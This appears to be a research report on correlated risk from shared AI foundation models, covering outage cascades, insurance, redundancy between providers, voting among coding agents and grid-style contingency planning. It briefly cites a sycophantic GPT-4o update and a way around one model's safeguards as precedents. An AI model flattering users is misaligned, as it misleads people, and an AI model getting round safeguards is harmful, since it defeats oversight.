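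Assuming a single value of *r* can also make the largest cascades look far rarer than they are. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) used the same outage records and found that the longer a cascade has lasted, the more likely it is to continue. According to the fitted curve, a first generation leads to a second about 17% of the time, a second leads to a third 38% of the time, and a third leads to a fourth 52% of the time. About one cascade in 200 reaches ten generations, compared with about one in ten million if the chance had stayed at 17% throughout. A weakened grid has less capacity left to absorb the next loss, and the same would be true of AI providers taking on each other's customers.

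Nobody seems to have published an estimate of *r* for AI services. The closest figures are the spread rates that Xie and colleagues fitted, but those describe how an error passes between agents in one team. In a team of five where every agent hears from all the others, a *β* of 0.37 would mean that one mistaken agent convinces about 1.5 of the other four in the next round. That is well above 1, but it can't be used to estimate whether an outage at Anthropic would cause one at OpenAI.

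Public records include too few failures to establish whether one sets off the next. Dobson calculated that a utility needs records of roughly 1,000 cascades, including those that stop at once, to usefully estimate how often large ones occur. The utility he studied had about 480 a year, so it would need about two years of records. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot together had 51 disruption days in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would take about five years to reach 1,000 disruption days, and the companies and their systems would have changed substantially by then. Ratios for failures inside a single provider should be much easier to estimate, because its engineers already log faults in individual servers and databases that customers never notice.

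## How large could the losses be?

Insurers have a direct reason to estimate these losses, because they pay when many customers lose money at once. Their business usually depends on customers having losses at different times. Only some warehouses burn down each year, for example, so the total is fairly predictable. But a fault in a foundation model could hit thousands of policyholders in the same week.

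### What correlation does to an insurer

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance of a loss this year. It should expect 100 losses, however they are related. What changes is the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from the average. For *n* policyholders who each have a probability *p* of a loss, with a correlation *ρ* between any two of them, it is

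√(*np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

If the losses are independent, the correlation *ρ* is 0 and the standard deviation is about 10. If *ρ* is only 0.05, the standard deviation is about 223. The 0.05 is illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation for AI losses.

| Policyholders | Expected losses | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if *ρ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
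| 10,000 | 100 | 10 (10% of expected) | 223 (223%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 22,200 (222%) |

Signing up more customers makes an ordinary insurer safer, but it hardly helps one whose customers share a cause of loss.

The number of losses can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 223 around an average of 100 means that most years are slightly better than average and a rare year is far worse. For example, there could be about 78 losses in each of 99 years and about 2,300 in the hundredth. An insurer with records of only 20 ordinary years would underestimate its customers' risk and charge too little.

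*The coverage gap*, published by aicentral, cites a Financial Times interview with Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker. He said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The total depends as much on the typical size of a loss as on the number of companies that suffer one. If 10,000 companies lose $50,000 each, the total is $500 million, which he thinks insurers can absorb when it comes from a single company. If they lose $1 million each, the total is $10 billion.

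### What insurers have done

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, effective 1 January 2026. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Other insurers still cover AI losses but apply a sublimit, a cap well below the policy's overall limit.

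A filing gives an insurer only the option to exclude AI losses, so "retreat" may be slightly too strong a word. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. RAND researchers read insurers' filings and found that most of the market had taken no position on AI (Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). If a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may well have to pay for losses AI causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies, where nobody has priced it.

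New stand-alone policies generally have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Some policies also leave out the companies most exposed to a provider's failure. An AI extension to AXA XL's cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes losses from failures at model providers as currently uninsurable and advises insurers to exclude them for now.

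*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 classes of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions as of May 2026. It found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of those, 53% were offers of cover, 28% were unclear and 20% were exclusions. The 53% is an upper bound, because the paper relied largely on marketing material and a policy's actual wording may be narrower. Some of the threats also overlap.

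They identify dependence on a few foundation models as the only truly new insurance problem among the 55. They found no product that covers losses that add up across many policyholders. In their analysis, the risk fails three of six tests of insurability: the losses aren't independent, the possible loss has no limit, and no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover it.

Insurers can partly address the second of these failures by setting limits. A sublimit of $50,000 on each of 10,000 policies would cap total payouts at $500 million, but a company might lose far more than $50,000.

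Insurers also struggle to see where the risk is. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum point out in *AI Catastrophe Risk* that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not easily what it uses Claude for. A company that uses it to draft memos can look the same to an insurer as one that uses it to approve payments.

### Estimates for cloud outages

There seems to be no published estimate of the losses from an outage at a foundation model provider. The closest figures are for cloud platform failures, which insurers have modelled for years.

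Three days after the AWS failure of 20 October 2025, CyberCube, a company that sells risk models to insurers, estimated the insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. It thought the low end was more likely, because the outage was short, Amazon would probably compensate customers and many companies wouldn't bother to claim. According to Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages*, the effects lasted up to 12 hours. CyberCube put the number of affected organisations at nearly 70,000, so its estimates work out to an average of about $540 to $8,300 per organisation, excluding uninsured losses.

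Leung and colleagues say their thesis would be wrong if a provider's failure caused widespread losses without disrupting the insurance market. The AWS outage was fairly close to such a case, although AWS is a cloud platform and not a model. CyberCube judged the outage well within what insurers expect. Short outages therefore look insurable, even when they affect tens of thousands of companies at once.

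Other estimates are higher, partly because they count different things. An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 caused losses of $5 billion to $15 billion, according to industry assessments cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. In Britain, the Cyber Monitoring Centre and Parametrix, a company that insures against outages, estimated that a 24-hour failure of one AWS region would cost £1 billion in lost revenue if it hit Dublin and £650 million if it hit Northern Virginia (Salivio, 2026, *UK firms face major cloud outage risk, report says*).

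The British estimates include only companies that the outage hits directly. In CIR Magazine's *Cloud outage could cost UK firms £1bn, report warns*, the centre's chief executive said that knock-on effects on those companies' customers would probably make actual losses significantly higher. But lost revenue can overstate the harm to the economy, because a shopper who can't buy something today may buy it tomorrow or from another shop.

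The study's estimate of dependence also varies greatly with how companies are counted. Parametrix (2026) announced that more than 60% of UK companies depend on the cloud for critical functions. According to Computer Weekly, only 11% of companies do, and the figure rises to 64% when companies are weighted by revenue.

### Lost hours, wrong decisions and physical harm

An outage mainly costs working time. A rough estimate of the loss is the number of affected workers, times the value of an hour's work, times the share of that work that they can neither do another way nor catch up on later. Suppose an outage affects 5 million people whose work is worth $60 an hour, and a fifth of it is lost for good:

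5,000,000 × $60 × 0.2 = $60 million an hour

A three-hour outage would then cost $180 million. An outage would have to last about 1,670 working hours, or roughly ten months, to cost $100 billion. But if 50 million people depended on the model and lost half their work, the outage would cost $1.5 billion an hour and reach $100 billion in just over eight working days. These inputs are invented, but they show how quickly the cost rises as people rely on models more.

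Wrong decisions can cost more because they may continue unnoticed. If an update made a model misread a tax rule, 10,000 accounting firms might each file 20 wrong returns a week. At $1,000 to correct each return, the cost would grow by $200 million a week and reach $2 billion after ten weeks. The returns already filed would still need correcting after the model was fixed.

Most of that bill would probably stay with the accounting firms and their insurers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other providers have similar terms, according to CSIS. A firm that had paid OpenAI $10,000 in that period and faced $200,000 in claims could recover at most $10,000. Copyright claims are an exception because several providers protect customers against them. A single court ruling could also make many firms liable at once for the same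 kind of mistake, a risk that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists separately from technical faults.

Actual cases give little idea of what a typical mistake by a model costs. CSIS lists losses ranging from C$812, which Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot invented a refund policy, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and wrongly attributes them all to systems confidently generating false content. The settlement concerned pirated books that Anthropic used for training, and another case on the list, a $25 million theft from the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud by criminals using deepfakes.

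Physical harm doesn't depend on lost hours in the same way. If a model helps an ambulance service decide which call to answer first, a ten-minute fault could kill someone. Laux and colleagues treat physical harm as a separate category of events, but the accidents they cite are a Tesla crash, a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian and a factory robot that fell on a worker. None of these came from a foundation model that many companies shared, and each happened in one place.

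Underwriters surveyed by the Lloyd's Market Association saw considerable potential for AI losses in professional services such as law and accounting. They rated it low in an accident and health insurance scenario and minimal in a product recall scenario. Their answers are mostly informed guesses, because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI.

### What a catastrophe would require

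An outage would cause large losses only if it lasted a long time, stopped work that can't wait and left staff unable to do that work by hand. A hospital that can return to paper records, for example, might cope for days. Bad answers are dangerous only if the model makes or strongly influences important decisions and the damage happens before anyone notices.

The events of 2026 were far less severe than this. The September outages lasted only hours, and the June withdrawal left other Claude models running. There seem to be no reports of deaths, bankruptcies or large insurance claims from either. This is fairly good evidence that short outages are tolerable at current levels of dependence. It is much weaker evidence about losses from bad answers, which companies may not discover or may keep quiet about.

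*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of GDP over five years, the largest figure in the debate. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes this as a risk scenario, not a forecast. If 10,000 companies shared the $100 billion in damage equally, each would lose $10 million, about 1,200 times the highest average loss per company for the AWS outage.

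Losses would reach trillions rather than billions only if panic led insurers to withdraw cover, companies to stop using AI and investors to pull out. The paper's main precedent is the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost about $56 billion in lives and property and about $150 billion in total, in 2026 dollars. The total was less than three times the direct damage, whereas a $3 trillion loss from an AI failure would be 30 times the direct damage. The multiple could be higher than in 2001, because government support limited the damage then and the US economy now depends heavily on AI investment, but the precedent doesn't come close to supporting a multiple of 30.

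Losses in the trillions are more plausible for a system that almost everyone needs and nobody can quickly replace. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a cyberattack on a major payment system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. They put the chance of such an attack at about 3.3%, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. Foundation models don't yet have that role, but they could if banks came to need them to approve payments.

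Many of the strongest warnings come from companies that sell or arrange insurance. An AI insurer led the work on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, with co-authors from Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere. In an announcement by Lockton Re (2026), a reinsurance broker, a co-founder of the AI insurer Armilla said that AI would create systemic risk events and that only the timing was uncertain. CyberCube's calm view of the AWS outage also suits its business, since its customers want to believe that their models work.

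Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list anything that might go badly wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is.

### Who would pay?

If private insurers can't cover the largest losses, governments may have to. The United States has shared the risk of nuclear accidents this way since 1957. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar arrangement for AI. It notes, however, that the country has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, whereas companies have built foundation models into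 millions of business processes. After an AI failure, officials would first have to establish which losses it had caused.

Catastrophe bonds face the same difficulty. Investors who buy one lose some or all of their money if a specified event occurs, such as a hurricane of a certain strength. Leung and colleagues found no accepted equivalent of such an event for AI. A bond that paid out whenever Claude was down for three hours might pay when hardly anyone had lost much, and it would pay nothing if Claude stayed online but gave thousands of companies the same bad advice.

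## How much protection does a second model give?

A company might want a second model to provide answers when the first one is down, or to catch the first one's mistakes. Engineers treat availability and correctness as separate problems because a backup can solve one without helping with the other.

### Two providers, each down 0.5% of the time

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the providers' published availability figures for the 90 days to 4 September 2026. The Claude API was available 99.5% of the time and OpenAI's APIs 99.94%. These are averages over many models and types of customer, so a particular customer may have had much better or worse availability.

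A provider that is down 0.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. Suppose a company has two such providers and can switch between them instantly. If they fail independently, both are down for

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours

or 13 minutes a year. On paper, the second contract has cut downtime by a factor of 200, which ought to make anyone suspicious.

Nuclear engineers learned to distrust this kind of sum, because a reactor depends on backup pumps and generators that a single flood or bad maintenance procedure can disable together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such events to the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of a component's failures that also take out its backup. If each provider is down for a fraction *q* of the time,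 both are down for

*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

of the time. The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences.

| Beta factor | Both down from a shared cause | Both down by coincidence | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 0.01 | 26 minutes | 13 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4.4 hours | 11 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| 0.3 | 13.1 hours | 6 minutes | 13.2 hours |
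| 1 | 43.8 hours | 0 | 43.8 hours |

With a beta factor of 0.1, nine failures in ten stay with one provider, but joint downtime is still about 20 times what it would be if failures were independent. Shared causes produce more joint downtime than coincidences once *β* is larger than *q*, which here means once more than one failure in 200 has a shared cause.

The beta factor model also predicts little benefit from a third provider. With a beta factor of 0.1, adding one reduces the total from 4.6 hours to 4.4, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every component at once, as PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model* explains. This assumption is sometimes too pessimistic. During the outages of 3 September, outside monitoring of Gemini's API showed only a short rise in failures, according to Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026). Alongside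 the beta factor, a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists more detailed models that can represent a cause that disables only some of the components.

### Looking for the real beta factor

The 0.1 is only illustrative. Nobody seems to have published a beta factor for any pair of AI providers, but some of the data needed to estimate one now exists.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a public registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Anthropic had 303 disruptions that affected developers and lasted 1 to 24 hours, totaling 838 hours. OpenAI had 175, totaling 887 hours. Each company therefore had some kind of problem about 5% of the time, roughly ten times the 0.5% in the example. The most likely reason for the gap is that many incidents affect only certain models or a fraction of calls, while a status page averages over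 all models and calls.

The difference matters a great deal for interpreting a bad morning. The registry covers about 16,000 hours, so if the two companies' disruptions were independent, they would overlap for

838 × 887 / 16,000 ≈ 46 hours

or about two hours a month. On this basis, an overlap between Claude and ChatGPT is fairly routine. The uptime figures for the two chat services, 99.4% and 99.64%, suggest the opposite: they imply less than three minutes of joint downtime per quarter by chance.

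Wu doesn't report how many hours the two companies' disruptions shared. The closest figure is from one part of the analysis, where 108 of 156 outage episodes overlapped no other disruption and the other 31% did. That 31% isn't a beta factor, because it includes coincidences and overlaps with cloud failures, and because Wu had already merged overlapping Anthropic and OpenAI outages into single episodes. Anyone with the registry's start and end times could calculate the beta factor.

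Providers' explanations of their outages are limited evidence of how much a second model would help. 95% of status reports gave no cause. Where providers did give one, it was an upstream cloud supplier in 27% of cases, a deployment or configuration change in 20%, and too little capacity in 19%. Companies may also be quicker to explain an outage when a supplier is to blame. A cloud fault disrupts two providers only if both depend on the part of the cloud that failed. Customers often can't check this. Few would have guessed, for example, that Anthropic rented computers in Memphis from the owner of Grok's developer.

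The outages on 3 September allow a very rough estimate of the beta factor. ChatGPT was down for about 467 minutes in the 90 days that Notebookcheck looked at, and its outage that morning overlapped with Claude's for between 34 and 93 minutes. Dividing the overlap by ChatGPT's total downtime gives a beta factor of 0.07 to 0.20. However, this estimate is based on one event, in a quarter that attracted attention because of that event. It also counts minutes of partial trouble as full downtime, and the overlap may have been a coincidence. A beta factor of 0.1 is therefore plausible, but so is one several times smaller.

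### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

Correctness is a harder problem, and software engineers have worked on it since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. If the teams' mistakes are independent and each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, two or more should fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

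John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in a 1986 experiment. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on radar points and 15 mostly geometric conditions. They ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, even though the students had worked separately.

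Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and each program has a 50% chance of failing on any of them, while no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs fail together on

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%

of inputs, a hundred times the 0.0025% that one would get by multiplying their failure rates. Nobody copied anyone, and on any given hard input the two programs still fail independently. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the general rule as

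chance that both fail = (rate of A × rate of B) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B. It can be negative. If A struggles mainly with inputs that B finds easy, the pair does better than two independent programs would, and later theorists hoped to achieve this by forcing teams to use different methods.

### The same experiment with coding agents

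Hiring 27 programmers to each write their own version of a program is expensive, but an AI agent can write another version for very little. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each wrote the program once. Twelve configurations produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer in a screening test of 200 cases. They ran the other 48 programs on a million random inputs.

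At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Mixing agents did not prevent shared failures. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed.

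Both results can be true if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, which would fit the published counts almost exactly. A group of three would then fail on those inputs whenever it contains at least two of the 18, which happens in 31% of groups. A single randomly chosen program would have the fault 37.5% of the time, so voting hardly helps against it, though voting is excellent at removing other failures.

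| Average failures per million inputs | Single program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| From the fault that 18 programs share | 157 | 131 |
| From all other faults | 230 | Less than 0.1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

The 66% reduction also depends heavily on one program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the same arithmetic gives an average of about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a vote, a reduction of 29%.

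The shared fault is a geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 contains them all, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the faulty programs incorrectly find that the points don't fit.

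Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for a smaller group of faults, where the specification doesn't define how to measure an angle and two readings give different answers in borderline cases. The circle fault looks more like a plain error, on the same kind of problem that the students also got wrong in 1986.

### How much of the possible gain does voting achieve?

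Results from one specification are limited evidence about programming in general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 contest problems, 12 models and five programming languages in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they found that 88% of single programs and 91% of five-way votes were fully correct. Voting gave 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

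Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or rewording the request. The best pairing, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs. The models tested are mostly small or older, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to the best models of late 2026.

Programs that failed in different ways often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, about finding connected values on a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most of these programs relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored its layout. A company that counted patterns of failure would have greatly overestimated how diverse its programs were.

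Voting also needs answers that a computer can compare. Checking whether two numbers match is easy, but three models asked to summarise a contract will write three different summaries, and something has to judge whether they agree. If another language model does this, it may make the same mistake as the models it is checking.

Ghanem therefore recommends checks of a different kind, such as test suites, program analysers and formal proofs, which don't share a model's blind spots for the faults they cover. A person can also check the model's work, but their judgment is less independent once they have seen the model's verdict. Ghanem suggests testing any proposed checker by comparing how often it misses the first model's own errors with how often it misses errors that someone planted separately. If it misses 20% of the planted errors and 60% of the model's own, the ratio is 3, and the pair is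 much less safe than one would expect from the checker's general record.

### What happens when people try to switch

Wu's study offers some rare evidence on whether people switch successfully in practice. It tracks developers of automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain, where each release of a new program leaves a public record. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of blockchain addresses releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). If everyone could switch smoothly to another coding assistant, the number should have dropped little or not at all. Programs already in use kept trading at about their normal rate because they don't call a language model while they trade.

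Much of the work seems to have been delayed rather than lost. Releases appeared to pick up three days later, and the four-day total was about 15% lower, a result only just distinguishable from zero. Wu also found no clear drop when counting outage hours at all 17 model companies together. The blockchain doesn't record which assistant developers used, so some may well have switched without trouble.

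A gateway can switch providers automatically, but only after it detects a failure. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, found that some return an error message with a status code that means success, or an empty reply with no explanation. It also reports that the share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others. Failover software that checks only error codes will miss some of these problems.

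The gateway can also fail. If it is down 0.05% of the time, that adds up to 4.4 hours a year, as much as all the shared failures in the example with a beta factor of 0.1. *FailureAtlas*, by two engineers at a company that makes gateways, describes a gateway that counted the calls in progress but didn't reduce the count after a call failed. During a provider's outage, the count would climb to its limit and stay there, so the gateway would refuse calls when customers most needed it to reroute them. In another fault, two simultaneous calls in one conversation overwrote each other's additions to the history. Every call reported success, and the only symptom was slightly worse answers from the model.

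Switching to a backup model can also lose the conversation. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) staged 750 failovers and tested whether the backup model could still supply a fact from earlier in the conversation. It could in 99.2% of cases when their system forwarded the full history, but in almost none under what they call the industry-standard method. This comparison means little because their version of the standard method deliberately discards everything but the last message. They acknowledge that applications normally send the whole history with each call, and that existing gateways pass on the same request. The risk is mainly to applications that rely on the provider to store the conversation.

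Switching models partway through a conversation can affect performance even when the new model has the full history. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested nine models taking over conversations from one another for a single turn, and found measurable changes in performance that depended on which model replaced which. In questions about a written passage, the new model sometimes stuck to the previous model's answers when it should have gone back to the passage. A backup that takes over after the first model makes a mistake may therefore repeat it.

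### Prompts that fit only one model

Developers often spend weeks adjusting a prompt, the instructions an application sends with each call, until a particular model behaves as they want. The evidence on whether such a prompt works elsewhere is mixed:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tried prompts tuned for each of 11 models on the others, in a reasoning test. Most made no difference or did harm, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.
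- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually did transfer. Those made for one Gemma model worked on all five others, with an average score of 96.7%, but one made for a Qwen model worked on none of them.
- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), one model's prompt improved all seven others. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five others worse.

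The average loss in performance is small enough that a backup model with an unadjusted prompt is often adequate for a few hours. Occasionally, though, the prompt fails completely on the backup, and nobody can predict this from how well it works on the main model. Running the backup on a few hundred real requests before an outage would reveal such a failure.

Companies have to do some of the work of preparing a backup model anyway. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), providers retire their models roughly every 12 months, and every product built on a retired model has to move to another. A company that keeps its test cases from the last migration has already done much of what it needs for a backup. But the tests go out of date each time either model changes, so a backup that worked six months ago may no longer work.

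A standby that receives no calls costs little beyond this testing. Checking every answer with a second model is much more expensive. At the average token prices that Guancha reported, a second closed model doubles the bill and an open one adds about 19%. A company could instead check only the decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

### Running an open-weight model locally

Notebookcheck suggests a model on the user's own hardware as a more dependable backup than a second subscription. Some local models now fit on a phone, while Meta's free Muse Glimmer needs a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Local models are not as good as the large hosted ones. They may be good enough for sorting emails or pulling dates out of invoices, but a programmer who relies on Claude for difficult work would notice the difference at once.

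The attraction is independence. A local model doesn't need the provider's data centre or even an internet connection, and a legal order to withdraw a hosted model, like the one in June, wouldn't delete weights that a company had already downloaded. It can therefore be a better backup than a more reliable service in the cloud. Suppose a company's own server is down 2% of the time, four times as much as a typical provider, but shares only 1% of the main provider's failures. In a year, the company has neither model for

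43.8 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 1.3 hours

compared with 4.6 hours for two cloud providers with a beta factor of 0.1. These inputs are invented too, and the comparison assumes that the server can handle all of the company's calls.

Keeping a self-hosted open model running is the hard part. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analysed 705 failures reported by users of open models and found that the main causes were configuration, deployment and the surrounding software. Flaws in the models themselves mattered much less. The study doesn't show how often such systems fail, because nobody knows how many run without trouble, but it suggests that a company running its own backup model will need its own engineers. Renting the same open model from a hosting company avoids that need, but may put the backup in the same cloud as the main model.

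### The case for one good model

There is a reasonable case for most companies choosing the best model they can find and focusing their effort on it. No combination of models that Nogueira and colleagues tested beat the strongest one alone. The best pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. In the missile experiment, none of the 11 programs by OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening failed, so a company that used only Codex would have done better than one that took a vote of three programs chosen at random. But this would have been hard to know in advance, because all 48 programs had passed the same 200 tests.

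Weaker models can do active harm in a vote. If the best model is wrong 2% of the time and two others 15% of the time, a majority vote is wrong

2 × (0.02 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.15² × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.15² ≈ 2.8%

of the time at worst (if the wrong models always agree), even though all three fail independently. The two weaker models outvote the good one too often.

Standardising on one model also means that faults can be found and fixed in one place. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025, everyone who used ChatGPT had the old version back within about a day. If 20 companies had each served some of those users with their own modified copy, each company would have had to find the problem itself. A customer with one provider likewise has only one set of updates to test and one supplier to trust with its data.

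When everyone uses one model, a fault reaches all users as quickly as a repair does, but the average harm can be the same as when users are spread across several models. Suppose there are five equally good models, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If everyone uses the same one, there is a 10% chance that all users suffer a fault. If users divide evenly among the five, there is a 41% chance that at least one group does, but usually only a fifth of users at a time. On average, 10% of users suffer a fault in both cases. If the attention that comes with a single model cut its chance of a fault to 5%, standardising on it would halve that average.

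The argument fails where harm grows faster than the number of users affected. If one hospital's triage system goes wrong, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, but only if that hospital's system still works. By contrast, the harm from a faulty writing assistant grows in proportion to the number of companies using it.

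## What would an N-1 rule for AI-dependent services require?

To apply the N-1 criterion to a real system, somebody has to list the components it might lose, decide how much harm is acceptable from each loss, and show that the system stays within that limit. Grid planners have detailed rules for this. Nobody seems to have written equivalent rules for services that run on AI models, so the AI version below is a sketch adapted from the grid's rules.

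### How grid planners apply N-1

NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, the North American planning standard, requires a new assessment every year. Planners build a computer model of their network at peak demand for one of the next two years and for the fifth year, and add at least one off-peak case. They also vary some assumptions, such as the demand forecast, to see whether the results hold.

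They then simulate the losses on a standard list. Each simulation must include everything that automatic equipment would disconnect after the first loss, without operator action. The grid must stay stable, and no cascade may follow. ITC Holdings (2023), which owns transmission lines in the American Midwest, counts a simulation as a cascade if three or more further components trip, but warns that cascades are extremely difficult to simulate accurately.

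Customers whose only connection was the failed component may lose power in any of these cases. The rules on cutting off anyone else depend on the loss:

| What the grid loses | May planners cut off other customers? |
|---|---|
| One generator, line or transformer | No, apart from a narrow exception of up to 75 megawatts in the United States |
| A generator and then, after operators adjust the system, another component | No, with the same exception |
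| A line and then, after adjustments, another line | Yes |
| Several components, because a breaker failed to open during a short circuit | Mostly no above 300 kilovolts, yes at lower voltages |
| Two lines on the same towers | Yes |
| Extreme events, such as two losses before operators can adjust, or a shutdown of nuclear plants over a shared design problem | No limit, but planners must study the worst ones |

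If the grid fails one of the ordinary tests, planners must draw up a plan to fix it, for example by building a line or changing the protection settings. If a study shows that an extreme event would cause a cascade, planners only have to evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, and the standard doesn't require them to carry any out. The nuclear example, which is the closest on the list to a flaw in a widely used foundation model, is one of these extreme events.

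NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* separately requires the operators who balance supply and demand to prepare reserves at least as large as their most severe single contingency, usually the loss of the biggest generator or import line. The definitions in a 2015 draft of the standard give them 15 minutes to restore the balance after a large loss and up to 90 more minutes to rebuild the reserve. They don't have to recover in time if several losses together exceed the most severe single contingency.

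Grid operators are supposed to use their reserves before they shed load, which means cutting off customers. A proposed rule for the western grid would have let operators shed load after a single loss instead of holding generation in reserve. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission called this detrimental to reliability in *Version One Regional Reliability Standard for Resource and Demand Balancing*.

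Operators also prepare for a total blackout. Most large power stations need outside electricity to start up, so operators keep a few that can start on their own and use them to restart the rest in stages, a process called a black start.

### A contingency list for a service built on a model

The grid's list names components, but a company that uses AI should probably begin with the functions that its customers can't do without, such as blocking a stolen card. It can then ask which losses would stop them. Four contingencies would cover most of what happened in 2025 and 2026:

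| Contingency | Closest precedent | Proposed limit on the harm | Evidence that the service would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main model is down for eight hours | Claude's outage of almost three hours on 3 September 2026 | Urgent requests continue and the rest can wait | Staff switch the model off at the busiest time of day and count the tasks they finish |
| The provider is gone for four weeks | The 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nearly normal service within two days | The service runs for a full week on the backup, under a contract that guarantees enough calls |
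| The model's behaviour changes silently | The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Staff notice within two days and can find the affected answers | Daily tests with known answers, and faults that managers plant to see how long staff take to notice |
| A vulnerability forces the main model and its backup off | None on this scale, though a way around Fable 5's safeguards led to the June order | Urgent requests continue without any language model | A drill in which staff use no model at all |

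The durations are judgement calls. Eight hours is longer than any of the three outages on 3 September, and four weeks is somewhat longer than the June withdrawal. A hospital might reasonably choose stricter limits than a shop.

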